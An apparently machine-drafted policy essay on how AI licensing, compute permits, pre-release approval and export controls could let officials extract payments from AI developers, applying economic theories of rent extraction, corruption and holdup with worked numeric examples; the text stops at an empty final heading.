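# Rent extraction risks in AI licensing and permitting regimes

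## What is rent extraction, and which AI permissions could it attach to?

Suppose a company has finished training an AI model but cannot release it until a government official approves it. Each week the official delays costs the company $50 million.

Economists use the term "rent extraction" for obtaining money or favours from a firm by threatening to harm it or to withhold permission. Adam Smith suspected that English kings kept the right to charter corporations mostly so that they could charge for it. In *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, the legal economist Fred McChesney (2002) discusses Smith's passage alongside the modern sale of casino licences. Rent extraction is relevant to AI because a few rules already in force let an official stop a company from training, releasing or exporting a model, and several proposals would do the same.

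### The terms, applied to one delayed model

Rent here means income above what it takes to keep a person, firm or asset in its present use. If the finished model would bring in $60 million a week and cost $10 million a week to run, the remaining $50 million is rent. The company may need most of that to recover what it spent on training, which may have been a billion dollars. Economists call this kind of income a quasi-rent, and McChesney points out that firms stop making large fixed investments when they cannot count on it. The official can still threaten it, because the training money is gone whatever the company does next.

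Rent seeking is a firm's effort to gain income through politics instead of through the market. Our company might lobby for approval rules so elaborate that only a firm with a large legal department could meet them. If officials oblige, they engage in rent creation, which means raising a firm's profits in return for support, for instance by keeping rivals out. In McChesney's example, a government lets dairies fix the price of milk above the competitive price. Their rent is the difference between the two prices multiplied by the quantity they still sell. The dairies and the politicians both gain at the expense of people who buy milk. An official could do the same for our company by approving its model at once and taking two years to decide on a competitor's.

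Extraction leaves the company worse off. The official lets the company know that approval may take another four weeks, at a cost of $200 million, and that a favour would speed things up. If the company believes this, paying anything less than $200 million is better than waiting, but it still ends up poorer than if the official had done the job. McChesney compares this to robbery, where nobody would say that a man who hands his wallet to an armed thug is buying a special favour. Some American legislators used the slang terms "juice bills" and "fetchers" for bills they introduced so that the threatened industry would pay to have them withdrawn.

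Payments of this kind are hard to detect because the firm pays to keep something from happening. McChesney looked for evidence of them in share prices. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998) describes the test. Pharmaceutical companies lost market value after Bill Clinton's election in 1992 made price controls on drugs likely, and they did not regain it when the Democrats shelved the plan in September 1994 or when the Republicans won that November's elections. McChesney concluded that the missing value was what the firms had paid for protection. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the shares would also have stayed low if investors expected price controls to return some day.

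Officials can also create a rent and later extract it. Sidak notes that officials can try to extract rents that government created as well as rents that a firm earned by inventing something. For example, an official who has kept our company's rivals out for two years can then demand something in return for continuing to do so.

Rent creation and rent extraction are often confused with bribery, holdup and regulatory capture. Bribery is an illegal payment to an official for using public power as the payer wishes. It can accompany creation (the company pays to have a rival delayed) or extraction (it pays to end its own delay), but both can also happen without it, through lawful campaign donations or concessions to the government itself. Holdup means demanding better terms from someone who has already made an investment that they cannot recover. A cloud provider or a landlord can do this too,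 and our official is doing it if the demand arrives after the training run and relies on the billion dollars already spent. Regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public, is close to the opposite of extraction, because a captured official approves the model without examining it, while an extracting official may hold back a model they are quite sure is safe.

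### Five places to stand at the gate

A government could require permission at five points.

| Permission | Who decides | What the applicant stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's licence, to build frontier models at all | A national AI agency, in most proposals | The whole line of business, including work under way |
| Compute permit, to use more than a set amount of computing power for a training run | The same agency, or one that licenses data centres | Time on idle chips and contracted power, and a later start than rivals |
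| Pre-release approval, to put a finished model on the market | A government body that tests models | Income from the model while it is still ahead of competitors |
| Export licence, to sell a controlled good or technology to foreigners | In the United States, the Commerce Department | Foreign customers, and stock or capacity built for them |
| Safety certification, a formal finding that a developer or model meets a standard | A government office or an authorised private auditor | Customers who insist on the certificate, or the market itself where the law does |

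How much an official can extract depends heavily on when a company needs the permission. A company that fails to get a compute permit still has most of its money and can rent its chips to someone else. A company waiting for pre-release approval has already spent the money on a model, which loses value as competitors catch up. A developer's licence gives the agency leverage even after it is granted, because an official who can revoke it can make new demands every year.

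These categories also overlap in practice. In June 2026 the US government had only a voluntary framework for seeing models before release. That month, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two models made by the developer Anthropic. The company had to disable both for a time (Fortune, 2026), so the export power briefly worked as a power over release.

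### Where the licensing idea came from

AI licensing entered American politics with the support of companies that would have needed the licences. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to revoke those licences (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman was a little softer, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability.

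Nine days later, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. The data centre licence amounts to an early proposal for a compute permit. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the scheme to a driving licence, which drivers get by proving they can drive and lose if they drive recklessly. In September he told the Senate that Microsoft supported the framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and he singled out its licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

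*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early treatment of AI licensing. Some of the white paper's 24 listed authors were employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It describes a deployment licence, which a developer would obtain by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. It also describes a possible development licence, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. To keep small developers out of the system, it suggests exempting any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that would then have cost around $100 million in computing alone to reach. The paper says that licensing could well be excessive for the models of 2023, and that it would be justified only for activities with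 a potential for large-scale harm, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of this problem. They warned that regulators who know less than the industry are prone to capture, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that "corrupt or authoritarian regimes" could abuse a power to restrict frontier AI. They proposed remedies for capture, including cooling-off periods for officials who go to work for the firms they regulated, but mostly raised questions about abuse by governments, asking where the authority should sit, what checks it should face, and what minimum powers it needs. This difference matters because a rule that keeps officials at a distance from industry does little to stop an official who is already hostile and wants something.

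Critics at the time worried mainly about rent creation. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle applied his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which holds that bans on Sunday liquor sales last because both groups support them. Baptists object to drink, and bootleggers gain a day without legal competition. Altman appealed to public safety, as the Baptists appeal to morality, but Yandle suspected that he also had a bootlegger's commercial motive, since a sheltered market would favour the firm that had helped to write its standards.

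Altman's later positions complicate that reading. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* attributes this reversal mainly to Altman representing his business and fitting in with the mood. In June 2026 he was still urging Congress to fund government testing of models without making approval a condition of release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. If licences only benefited established firms, the best-known of them would have had reason to keep asking for them. Altman's position may have changed because a licence protects its holder only as long as the holder can trust whoever grants it, but a change of administration and political fashion would explain the shift equally well.

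### Why ask for permission in advance

Most products need no licence. The maker sells them and pays afterwards if they hurt someone, and this liability is usually enough to make the maker careful. Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the maker can pay, or when it is irreversible.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models may fall into this class, because developers can miss a dangerous ability in testing, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and models spread. Later penalties cannot reverse that spread. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model, LLaMA, and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. The leak did little harm, but a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would spread the same way. Models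 can also be stolen before release, and Anderljung and colleagues give this as their main reason for wanting to regulate development as well.

In 2023 such abilities were hypothetical. By April 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could independently find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. According to CSIS, an administration set on deregulating AI then briefly considered having the government review models before release.

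One objection to licences is that people can evade them. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecommunications, predicts "pirate AI", in which people use freely downloadable models to do what a licensed developer may not, much as pirate stations broadcast without a licence. This objection is strong for harms that smaller models can already cause, but weaker for new dangers if those appear first in the few models that cost the most to train, where licensing would be effective.

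The safety case for a licence is serious, and it depends on an official being able to block a release before it happens. That official can also demand payment for not blocking it. Penalties after the fact create less of this risk, although an official can also take payment for a promise not to prosecute.

### Telling extraction from a fee or a strict standard

Companies that dislike regulation have good reason to call it extortion, and officials who practise extortion will justify it on safety grounds. The definitions above suggest three tests for distinguishing extortion from legitimate regulation.

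One test for rent extraction is whether the payment matches the cost of review. If testing a model costs $2 million in salaries and computing time, a $2 million charge is a fee. A demand for $40 million, or for a share of revenue such as the US government attached to some chip export licences in 2025, reflects what the applicant can afford. A large charge does not prove extraction, because a legislature may want a firm to pay for risks it imposes on others, as with a pollution tax. But such a tax applies to everyone on the same schedule, and the official who decides the case cannot raise or waive it.

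It also matters whether published criteria would justify a refusal. The FCC sets technical limits for any device that emits a radio signal, and its former chairman recalls that even the toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet them. A much stricter limit might have kept Elmo out of the shops without any rent extraction, because the manufacturer, a rival or a judge could have measured the signal and checked whether it met the limit. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. If so, outsiders cannot check a refusal in the same way. There may be honest reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. But secrecy also makes an honest refusal and a corrupt one look alike from outside. Publication does not help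 much either if the criteria are as loose as "adequately safe", which would support any refusal.

The last test is whether a concession unrelated to safety changes the decision. If the official approves a model after the company repairs a flaw that let users obtain weapons instructions, the review has made the model safer. If approval follows a promise to build a data centre in a particular state, the model is as dangerous as it was before. McChesney gives an example from the 1960s, when many American towns banned cross-dressing. Jack Doroshow, who organised 46 drag pageants a year, would meet local officials and propose a donation to an unspecified charity, and the town would grant an exception. The officials need not have kept any of the money themselves. Firms can also offer a political endorsement, keep a plant open, or stay silent about a bill they would otherwise fight. Comparing fees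 with costs would not reveal any of these concessions.

This test is the most informative of the three but the hardest to apply, because outsiders can't see what the same official would have decided without the concession. They have to infer it from decisions on comparable models whose developers offered nothing, or from an objection that the official dropped the week a deal was signed, even though the model hadn't changed.

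## How does the power to refuse permission turn into payment?

For roughly eighty years, until about 1965, most people who studied regulation believed that governments regulated an industry because its market had failed. Ginsburg (1999), in *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, recounts how economists came to doubt this. Nobody could point to a plausible market failure in trucking or air travel, both of which the US government regulated. Electricity distribution looked more like a natural monopoly, but George Stigler and Claire Friedland's study of it cast doubt on whether regulation noticeably affected prices. These findings suggested that regulation might be benefiting someone other than customers.

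### Regulation as something industries buy

Stigler proposed in 1971 that regulation is a product that governments supply and industries buy. A government can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, which no firm can do on its own, so firms bid for the use of that power. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* describes four things he said firms want from government: subsidies, control over who may enter their industry, rules that hamper substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not their first choice, because newcomers can claim them too. Firms pay with campaign contributions, jobs for party members or business for a politician's law firm. Consumers have more votes, but each loses so little that few bother to find out what happened.

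Stigler's evidence was weak. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on trucks where railway freight hauls were short, which is where trucks competed with railways most directly. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that the states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' account of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

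Sam Peltzman's 1976 version was less crude. His regulator wants as much total political support as possible, so no single group gets all it wants. A regulator who lets dairies fix the price of milk will set it below the price that would earn them the most, because the last few cents bring the dairies little extra profit and still annoy everyone who buys milk. This helps explain why industries often end up with costly rules that they fought. It was harder to explain why, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US government abolished many of the controls on airlines, trucking and natural gas that the industries had supposedly bought.

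### Payment for a law that never passes

In both versions the politician mostly waits for offers. Fred McChesney doubted that people with that much power would just wait. He proposed an alternative, rent extraction, in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), and later in a book, *Money for Nothing* (1997).

McChesney points out in *High Plains Drifters* (1998) that a firm should be as willing to pay to stop a law that would cost it $1 million as to obtain one worth $1 million. A private citizen would pay more to avoid the loss, since losing $1 million would hurt them more than gaining $1 million would help. The politician may also prefer the payment to the law. If the law is a tax, the proceeds go to the Treasury, whereas a contribution goes to the politician's campaign.

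McChesney uses the example of a $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. To illustrate the bargain with invented numbers, suppose brewers sell 6 million six-packs at $6 each. The cost of brewing each six-pack rises steadily from almost nothing for the first to $6 for the last, so the brewers earn $18 million above their running costs, and this money pays for their breweries. Suppose also that they lose a million sales for every dollar they add to the price.

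With the tax, the price rises to $6.50 and sales fall to 5.5 million. Brewers keep $5.50 of each sale, and their earnings above running costs fall to about $15.1 million. They would pay up to $2.9 million to avoid this. If they contribute $1 million to the right campaigns and the bill dies in committee, they are $1.9 million better off than with the tax. The legislators gain $1 million, and the brewers are $1 million poorer than if nobody had mentioned a beer tax. Because no law passed, a researcher who looks for the effects of regulation by reading statutes will miss this one.

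The legislators can also bring the bill back next year. McChesney describes a bill that members of Congress proposed every year and never passed. It dealt with product liability, the rules on when a manufacturer must pay for injuries its goods cause. Manufacturers and trial lawyers wanted opposite things, and both kept contributing. This is puzzling under Stigler's theory, because one side should eventually have received what it paid for.

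Politicians can easily extract payment from groups that are easy to find. McChesney imagines a tax of $1 on each of the 285 million people then living in the United States. If each person paid 25 cents to stop it, each member of Congress would receive about $133,000. But collecting the quarters would cost at least as much as they were worth, and most people would leave it to their neighbours to pay, so the threat is useless for raising money. Gun owners are also numerous and scattered, but the National Rifle Association has already gathered their money and can negotiate for them. McChesney thinks that the association may well have saved them from a ban, but that its existence also guarantees that they will face more threats.

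Frontier developers are at the far end of this scale. There are only a handful of them, their executives already meet officials regularly, and an official can make a demand of one company in a single phone call.

### When a firm can call the bluff

A threat earns nothing if the firm thinks the politician won't carry it out. McChesney accepts that legislators may sometimes have to pass a harmful law to keep their reputation, and quotes the economist Gordon Tullock's comparison with the Mafia, which occasionally burns down the building of someone who hasn't paid. In a review for the Independent Institute, D. Eric Schansberg questions whether a legislator would gain from doing this. Any benefit from the new law would be spread across all of Congress, but the voters it hurt might blame its sponsor. Schansberg also asks why Charles Schumer, a supporter of gun control, would threaten gun owners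 if the money they spend in response goes to his opponents.

These are good objections to a theory about Congress, but they are weaker when the theory is applied to an official who issues permits. That official needs no majority or new law, because our company's model stays off the market until the official acts. The same official can also make the demand and benefit from it. Voters who would punish a legislator for a new tax may not notice a late approval, and if they are worried about AI, they may welcome the delay.

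Private extortion is a crime, but McChesney observes that legislators decide what counts as extortion and have not outlawed their own. Sidak replies that firms can often refuse to pay and sue. In 1996 the FCC set the prices at which local telephone companies had to let competitors use their networks. The companies thought the prices were confiscatory and persuaded a federal appeals court to suspend the rules, and in 1997 to strike them down. Sidak concludes that a firm should discount any threat by the chance that a court will undo it. For example, if a measure would cost a firm $200 million, a court has a 50% chance of blocking it, and the lawsuit would cost $10 million, then refusing costs the firm $110 million on average, so it should pay no more than that to avoid the measure.

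When the court suspended the FCC's rules, the telephone companies could carry on as before. Suspending a refusal would not help a permit applicant in the same way, because it still could not release its model without approval. Our company would need a judge to order the official to decide, or to decide in its favour. If the judge took five weeks, the company would lose $250 million at $50 million a week, more than the $200 million at stake. Judicial review therefore protects a firm much better against new burdens than against delay, unless the law lets the firm proceed when the official is late.

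The firm also has to believe that paying will work. No court will enforce such a bargain, so an official who has received one favour can ask for another. Schansberg reports that McChesney treats the relationship as a repeated game, in which politicians who expect to stay in office long keep their word because they want to be paid again. By the same reasoning, a firm has less reason to pay an official who expects to leave within the year. Long relationships also have a drawback. Sidak points out that when firms pay politicians they trust, they also help keep those politicians in office.

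An extortionist has reason to leave the victim something. If politicians took everything, McChesney writes, nobody would create more wealth for them to threaten. Sidak adds that a large demand is more likely to become public. Both points suggest that the typical payment will be small compared with what the firm stands to lose, though for an AI model worth $50 million a week, it could still be a lot of money.

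How much politicians take also depends on how easily the firm can withdraw. In McChesney's model, as Schansberg explains it, politicians gain more from creating rents when customers will keep buying at almost any price, and more from extracting rents when producers cannot easily reduce supply. A developer that has already paid for its training run is one of these producers.

### How much of this happens?

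Sidak, citing the legal scholar Richard Epstein, compares successful extraction to the dog that didn't bark in the night, because it produces no lawsuit. The disputes that do reach court come from firms that refused to pay or were never asked to. Successful extraction is therefore hard to observe, but a contribution from a firm that seems to want nothing isn't necessarily evidence of a threat.

Schansberg also asks why firms that pay to avoid a threat don't spend the money on electing someone else. Rent creation works because the people who bear the cost don't notice it, and reform tends to follow when they do. Threatened firms, however, know what is happening to them. Perhaps challengers have too little chance of winning, or the firms expect any replacement to behave the same way. Schansberg finds neither answer fully satisfying.

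Some readers attribute a stronger claim to McChesney than he made. Ginsburg subtitled his review "Rent Extraction Rather than Rent Creation", but Schansberg stresses that the book presents extraction as a supplement to the older theory of rent creation. In a passage that Sidak quotes, McChesney says he has no compelling evidence that extraction is more common than rent creation, although he suspects that selling protection explains more of what happens in the United States. It is safest to expect both extraction and rent creation from an AI licence.

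One of McChesney's conclusions doesn't apply well to AI safety. He argues that the public may gain when firms pay politicians off, because the politicians would otherwise impose a harmful measure. His example is price controls on medicines, which he thinks would do real damage. But the argument depends on the threatened measure being harmful. If an official threatens to require a test that would have found a dangerous ability, and the developer pays to skip it, the public loses the part of the system that was worth having.

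### A permit as a good for sale

McChesney describes legislators who take payment for not acting, whereas an official who issues permits sells approval, though the two can be hard to tell apart. As president of Brazil, Fernando Collor de Mello froze all bank deposits over $1,200 for 18 months, supposedly to fight inflation. He then sold companies permission to unfreeze their accounts for a 10 per cent commission, according to reporting in the New York Times Magazine that McChesney cites.

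Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, analyse this kind of sale as if the official were a shopkeeper with no competitors. Suppose that 100 AI projects each need a permit. The most valuable is worth almost $100,000 to its owner, the next slightly less, and so on down to almost nothing. If the permit costs P thousand dollars, the number of projects that go ahead is

Q = 100 − P.

If 100 projects need permits, an official might sell 60 permits at $40,000 each or 40 at $60,000 each, and take $2.4 million either way. The official takes the most, $2.5 million, by selling 50 at $50,000 each. The other 50 projects do not happen, although approving them would have cost the official nothing.

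Now suppose the government charges an official fee of $20,000. Shleifer and Vishny distinguish two cases. In corruption without theft, the official passes the fee on to the treasury and collects a bribe on top. Each permit costs the official $20,000, so the most profitable total price rises to $60,000, of which $40,000 is the bribe. Only 40 projects go ahead. In corruption with theft, the official hides the sale and pays the treasury nothing, so the price goes back to $50,000.

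The applicants prefer theft, in which they pay the official a bribe instead of the fee, because it saves them $10,000 each. This gives them a reason to keep quiet, whereas a firm that pays a bribe on top of the full fee has a reason to report the official. Corruption with theft is therefore harder to detect and spreads more easily.

With AI, the fee would probably matter less than the safety standard. A developer might pass every required test and still have to pay an official for the approval, which corresponds to corruption without theft. This harms the developer but leaves the public no less safe. Or the official might accept a payment to waive the tests, which could save the developer months. The official has then traded away the public's protection, and both parties want to keep the deal secret. Companies' complaints about extortion are therefore a poor guide to how well a safety regime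 is working, because the worst deals would not produce any complaints.

Shleifer and Vishny also argue that secrecy makes bribery much more costly to an economy than a tax of the same size. A tax collector can openly take money from whatever activity yields the most. An official who takes bribes will favour transactions that are easy to hide, so a corrupt regulator has reason to prefer loose criteria and private meetings even where published rules would work.

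The example assumes that every firm pays the same price. That is realistic for an office that handles thousands of import permits, but an official who deals with five AI developers might know roughly what each one could afford. If the official could charge every project exactly what it was worth to its owner, all 100 would go ahead and the official would collect $5 million, twice as much as before. Because no project would be blocked, the system would seem to work well to anyone who counted only refusals. But firms would later decide that new projects were not worth starting.

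### Several officials, each with a veto

In the single-price case, each project might need two permits from officials who decide independently. If each official charged $25,000, the total would be $50,000 and they would share the full $2.5 million. But if one raises the price to $26,000, one project drops out, and that official's takings still rise from $1.25 million to $1.274 million, while the other's fall to $1.225 million. The other official has the same incentive, so both keep raising their prices until each charges about $33,300, when neither can gain by asking for more.

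In general, if n officials each control a required permit, each charges 100/(n+1) thousand dollars, and together they charge 100n/(n+1).

| Permits needed | Total price ($ thousand) | Projects that go ahead | Officials' combined takings ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

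When two officials set their bribes separately, a third of the projects that would have survived under one official disappear, and the officials collect less in total. Neither has a reason to charge less unless the other does too. This is why Shleifer and Vishny expect corruption to be highest under weak governments that cannot control their own agencies. A corrupt government that could control them would make its officials agree on a lower total price.

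Suppose a model's release requires the consent of a commerce department, an intelligence agency and a state regulator. Each could ask for a concession instead of money. The commerce department might want a factory in a particular district, the intelligence agency free access to the model, and the state a promise to keep jobs there. A small developer might give up at the third request. Yet each request could seem tolerable to the agency making it, because that agency considers the risk of losing its own concession and ignores what the others would lose.

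Giving one body the final decision would remove this stacking of demands, but the single official in the table still charges $50,000. Separate agencies may also be justified, since people who understand biological weapons may know little about computer security. Those agencies could advise the deciding body without holding vetoes. A second official can even make corruption harder if part of the job is to check the first one's work. This benefit does not appear in Shleifer and Vishny's model because its officials only sell permission.

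The surviving projects are also not necessarily the safe ones. The arithmetic counts every project that drops out as a loss, which would be wrong for a reckless project. But the price screens out the projects worth least to their owners, so a dangerous model with rich backers gets through, while a harmless one from a university may not.

### Several officials who issue the same permit

The result reverses if a firm needs only one permit and can get it from any of several officials. If one asks for $50,000, another can take all the business by asking for $49,000. As long as the officials do not collude, this undercutting drives the bribe towards zero, so the firm pays little more than the official fee.

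Competition between issuing offices works well against bribes for something like a passport, where every office is supposed to issue the same document and the applicant's entitlement is easy to check. It works less well for safety approvals. If offices can also undercut one another on the official fee or the tests, competition will reduce those too. A developer that can choose between two offices will go to the one that asks fewer questions, which gives an office that depends on applications for its budget a reason to ask fewer. Competition that removes the bribe may therefore also remove the review that protects the public. Preventing this requires a way to keep the standard the same everywhere, such as a separate body that retests a sample of approved models and punishes any office that approved a bad one.

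### Why officials create red tape

*A Theory of Misgovernance* (Banerjee, 1997) shows how officials can gain by creating pointless procedures themselves. A bribe that gets a firm past a pointless rule may therefore be no benefit overall, because the rule may exist only so that officials can charge for waiving it.

In Banerjee's model, an official hands out a limited number of permits to applicants who value them differently and cannot always pay what a permit is worth to them. Suppose there are 100 permits and 150 firms. A permit would earn $30 million for 50 of the firms and $10 million for the other 100, but no firm can raise more than $6 million in cash. The official can't tell the high-value firms from the low-value ones. The government checks a sample of the permits afterwards and fines the official if any low-value firm got a permit in place of a high-value one.

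An official who cared only about the public could sell guaranteed permits for $6 million each and raffle the remaining 50 among the low-value firms, charging each winner $2 million. A low-value firm would gain $4 million from a guaranteed permit and the same on average from the raffle, where it has an even chance of gaining $8 million, so it has no reason to pretend to be a high-value firm. High-value firms do better with the guarantee. Every high-value firm gets a permit, the rest go to low-value firms, nobody wastes any time, and the official collects $400 million.

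An official who wants money would rather charge everyone $6 million and collect $600 million. But this makes the raffle worth only $2 million to a low-value firm, so all 150 would ask for the guaranteed permit. The official therefore adds forms and waiting to the guaranteed permit. If these take up $2 million worth of each applicant's time, low-value firms go back to the raffle and high-value firms put up with them. The government finds that the permits went to the right firms, but the official has made an extra $200 million and the 50 high-value firms have wasted $100 million worth of time between them.

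Red tape comes partly from the government's good intentions. A government that wanted only money would let officials sell permits to the highest bidders and then take its share, with no need for forms. Banerjee finds the most red tape where a government that cares about the public tries to control officials who care about money, because it rewards them for results it can measure and they profit from what it can't. He concedes that this depends on a greedy government having a straightforward way to collect its share from officials. Even so, long delays at an AI regulator would not show that the government was cynical.

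In Banerjee's model, red tape disappears if firms can pay enough. If every firm could raise $10 million, the official could charge low-value firms that amount and high-value firms more, and the prices alone would separate the two groups. The leading AI developers may well be in this position, and there is no natural limit on how many models a regulator can approve. Banerjee's account better fits a scarce compute permit, where start-ups with little cash compete for a limited allocation. For a rich developer, a delay more likely serves the purpose McChesney described, which is to give the official something to sell.

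An official can use a well-intentioned rule as cover for harassing an applicant. Banerjee gives the example of forms that a government introduces to prevent favouritism. An official who wants to harass an applicant finds a small mistake in the forms and makes the applicant start again. A safety review involves far more documents than a typical permit, so it gives officials more places to find a mistake.

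Some red tape is useful. Guriev's *Red Tape and Corruption* studies the kind that reveals something about the applicant, as testing a model does. Too little of it is as much of a problem as too much, and an official who can take bribes for cutting it short is unlikely to provide the right amount. If a thorough evaluation takes four weeks, our company might bribe the official to finish it in two. The records would show an evaluation and an approval, and only the company and the official would know which tests were missing.

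## Why might AI developers be easy to hold up?

An official can demand more from a developer that has already paid for its training run than from one that has yet to start.

Economists first analyzed holdup in contracts between private firms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagined a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day and running it costs $1,500, so the printer only breaks even. If the deal collapsed, the printer could move the press elsewhere, but would get only $1,000 a day for it. Once the press is in place, the publisher can therefore cut the fee to slightly over $2,500 and the printer will keep printing. The $3,000 difference is called the quasi-rent. But if a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the same service, the first can't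 go below that, and only $2,000 a day is at risk. A firm's exposure to holdup depends on its next-best customer as well as on how much it has invested.

A printer can choose among many publishers before it invests in serving one of them, but afterwards each side is largely stuck with the other. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change a "fundamental transformation". No contract covers every eventuality, so either side may find an opening to demand new terms. An AI developer that needs its government's permission never has that choice of partners. Its main protection is that it can still decide not to train the model, and it loses this protection as it spends money on the model.

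### A $10 billion model that nobody trains

A hypothetical AI model costs $6 billion to train and will earn $10 billion, after running costs, if its developer can release it. The model is worth building because the developer would gain $4 billion.

Suppose the developer trains the model and then applies for approval. The $6 billion training cost can't be recovered whatever the official decides, so they bargain over the whole $10 billion. If they split it evenly, the official takes $5 billion in money or favours and the developer keeps $5 billion, which is $1 billion less than it spent on training. A developer that expects this won't train the model. The official then collects nothing, and customers never get a model that would have been worth more than it cost.

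If the two sides negotiate a binding agreement before training, the developer can still walk away without a loss, so they bargain over the $4 billion gain. If they split it evenly, the developer pays the official $2 billion, recovers its $6 billion and keeps $2 billion. The official also gets $2 billion instead of nothing, but only by giving up the power to ask for more later.

The even split is an assumption. The developer will go ahead whenever it expects the official to take less than 40% of the revenue, because it needs the other 60% to pay for training. If the official took 10%, or $1 billion, the developer would still make $3 billion. If training cost only $2 billion, the developer would go ahead even if it expected to lose half its revenue. Holdup is therefore most likely to stop projects with high training costs relative to their expected revenue.

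A developer can also protect itself by risking less. Suppose it could train a smaller model for $2 billion that would earn $5 billion. Without the official, this would be the worse choice, because the developer would make $3 billion instead of $4 billion. But if the official will take half the revenue, the developer would make $500 million on the smaller model and lose $1 billion on the larger one. So it trains the smaller model, the official approves it, and nobody outside the company knows that a better one was possible.

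Courts won't enforce a corrupt official's promise to ask for nothing more. An honest government can lawfully bind itself to approve any model that passes tests published before training starts. It can't sensibly promise to approve a particular model, since nobody knows everything a model can do before it exists. Any such commitment has to allow exceptions for dangers the tests did not anticipate, and an official can use those exceptions to make demands.

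### Holdup by honest governments

A regulator can hold up a firm without being corrupt. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, model a regulated utility that has made an irreversible investment. Once an electricity company has built a power station, for example, a regulator who cares only about customers could cut prices until they barely covered fuel and wages, and the company would keep the station running. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that even this regulator gains by committing in advance to let investors recover their capital. An AI regulator might face the same temptation, for instance to approve a finished model only if the developer gives every public school free access.

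Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, applied Williamson's approach to privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that quite different regulatory procedures could work as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. They concluded that without a credible commitment of this kind, long-term investment would not take place, and that in some countries state ownership might be the only feasible alternative. *The Institutions of Regulation* infers from this that detailed rules on prices and entry matter only once a country has limited its officials' discretion.

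These limits can be expensive. Jamaica gave its regulator little discretion and adjusted telephone prices continually to provide a high rate of return, an arrangement that also sheltered a monopoly. *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, a study of the Jamaican reforms, defends this as a "second-best" response to the country's institutions and reports that service became much better. Britain's limits were less rigid. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, note that investment jumped there although the country had no constitutional protection against regulatory discretion. A licence can itself protect its holder against the government that issued it. British Telecom's licence provided some protection because the regulator could change its terms only with the company's consent or after a separate competition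 body had examined the matter.

Telephone cables last for decades, so investors in them have to trust several future governments. An AI model earns its money much faster, which should make holdup less of a problem. If officials take too much from one model, they may soon find that the developer has not trained another. But this risk restrains officials only if the developer is free to stop investing.

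### What AI developers have at stake

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. The company is counting on much higher sales, and it will probably need to keep releasing better models to get them.

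The amount exposed to holdup is less than $895 billion, because Anthropic has not yet spent this money, may be able to cancel some contracts, and could rent spare computing power to others. Renting would bring in less if a regulator delayed several developers at once, since they would all have spare computing power to rent out.

Models also lose value quickly. Suppose the $10 billion model would earn $1 billion a month for ten months before a rival's newer model took its customers. A delay of more than four months would turn it into a loss, even if the official took nothing. Delay also reduces what a corrupt official can collect, which gives the official a reason to settle. But an official with several applications to consider can usually wait longer than a developer whose income depends on one of them.

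Investors may make waiting still more expensive. Drug companies lost market value in 1992 on the prospect of price controls, and news of a stalled review could similarly reduce a developer's value. If the developer was about to sell shares or borrow to pay for its next training run, raising the money would cost more. Its managers would then have reason to settle quickly and quietly, even in a dispute they expected to win.

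### Payments on the road to Aceh

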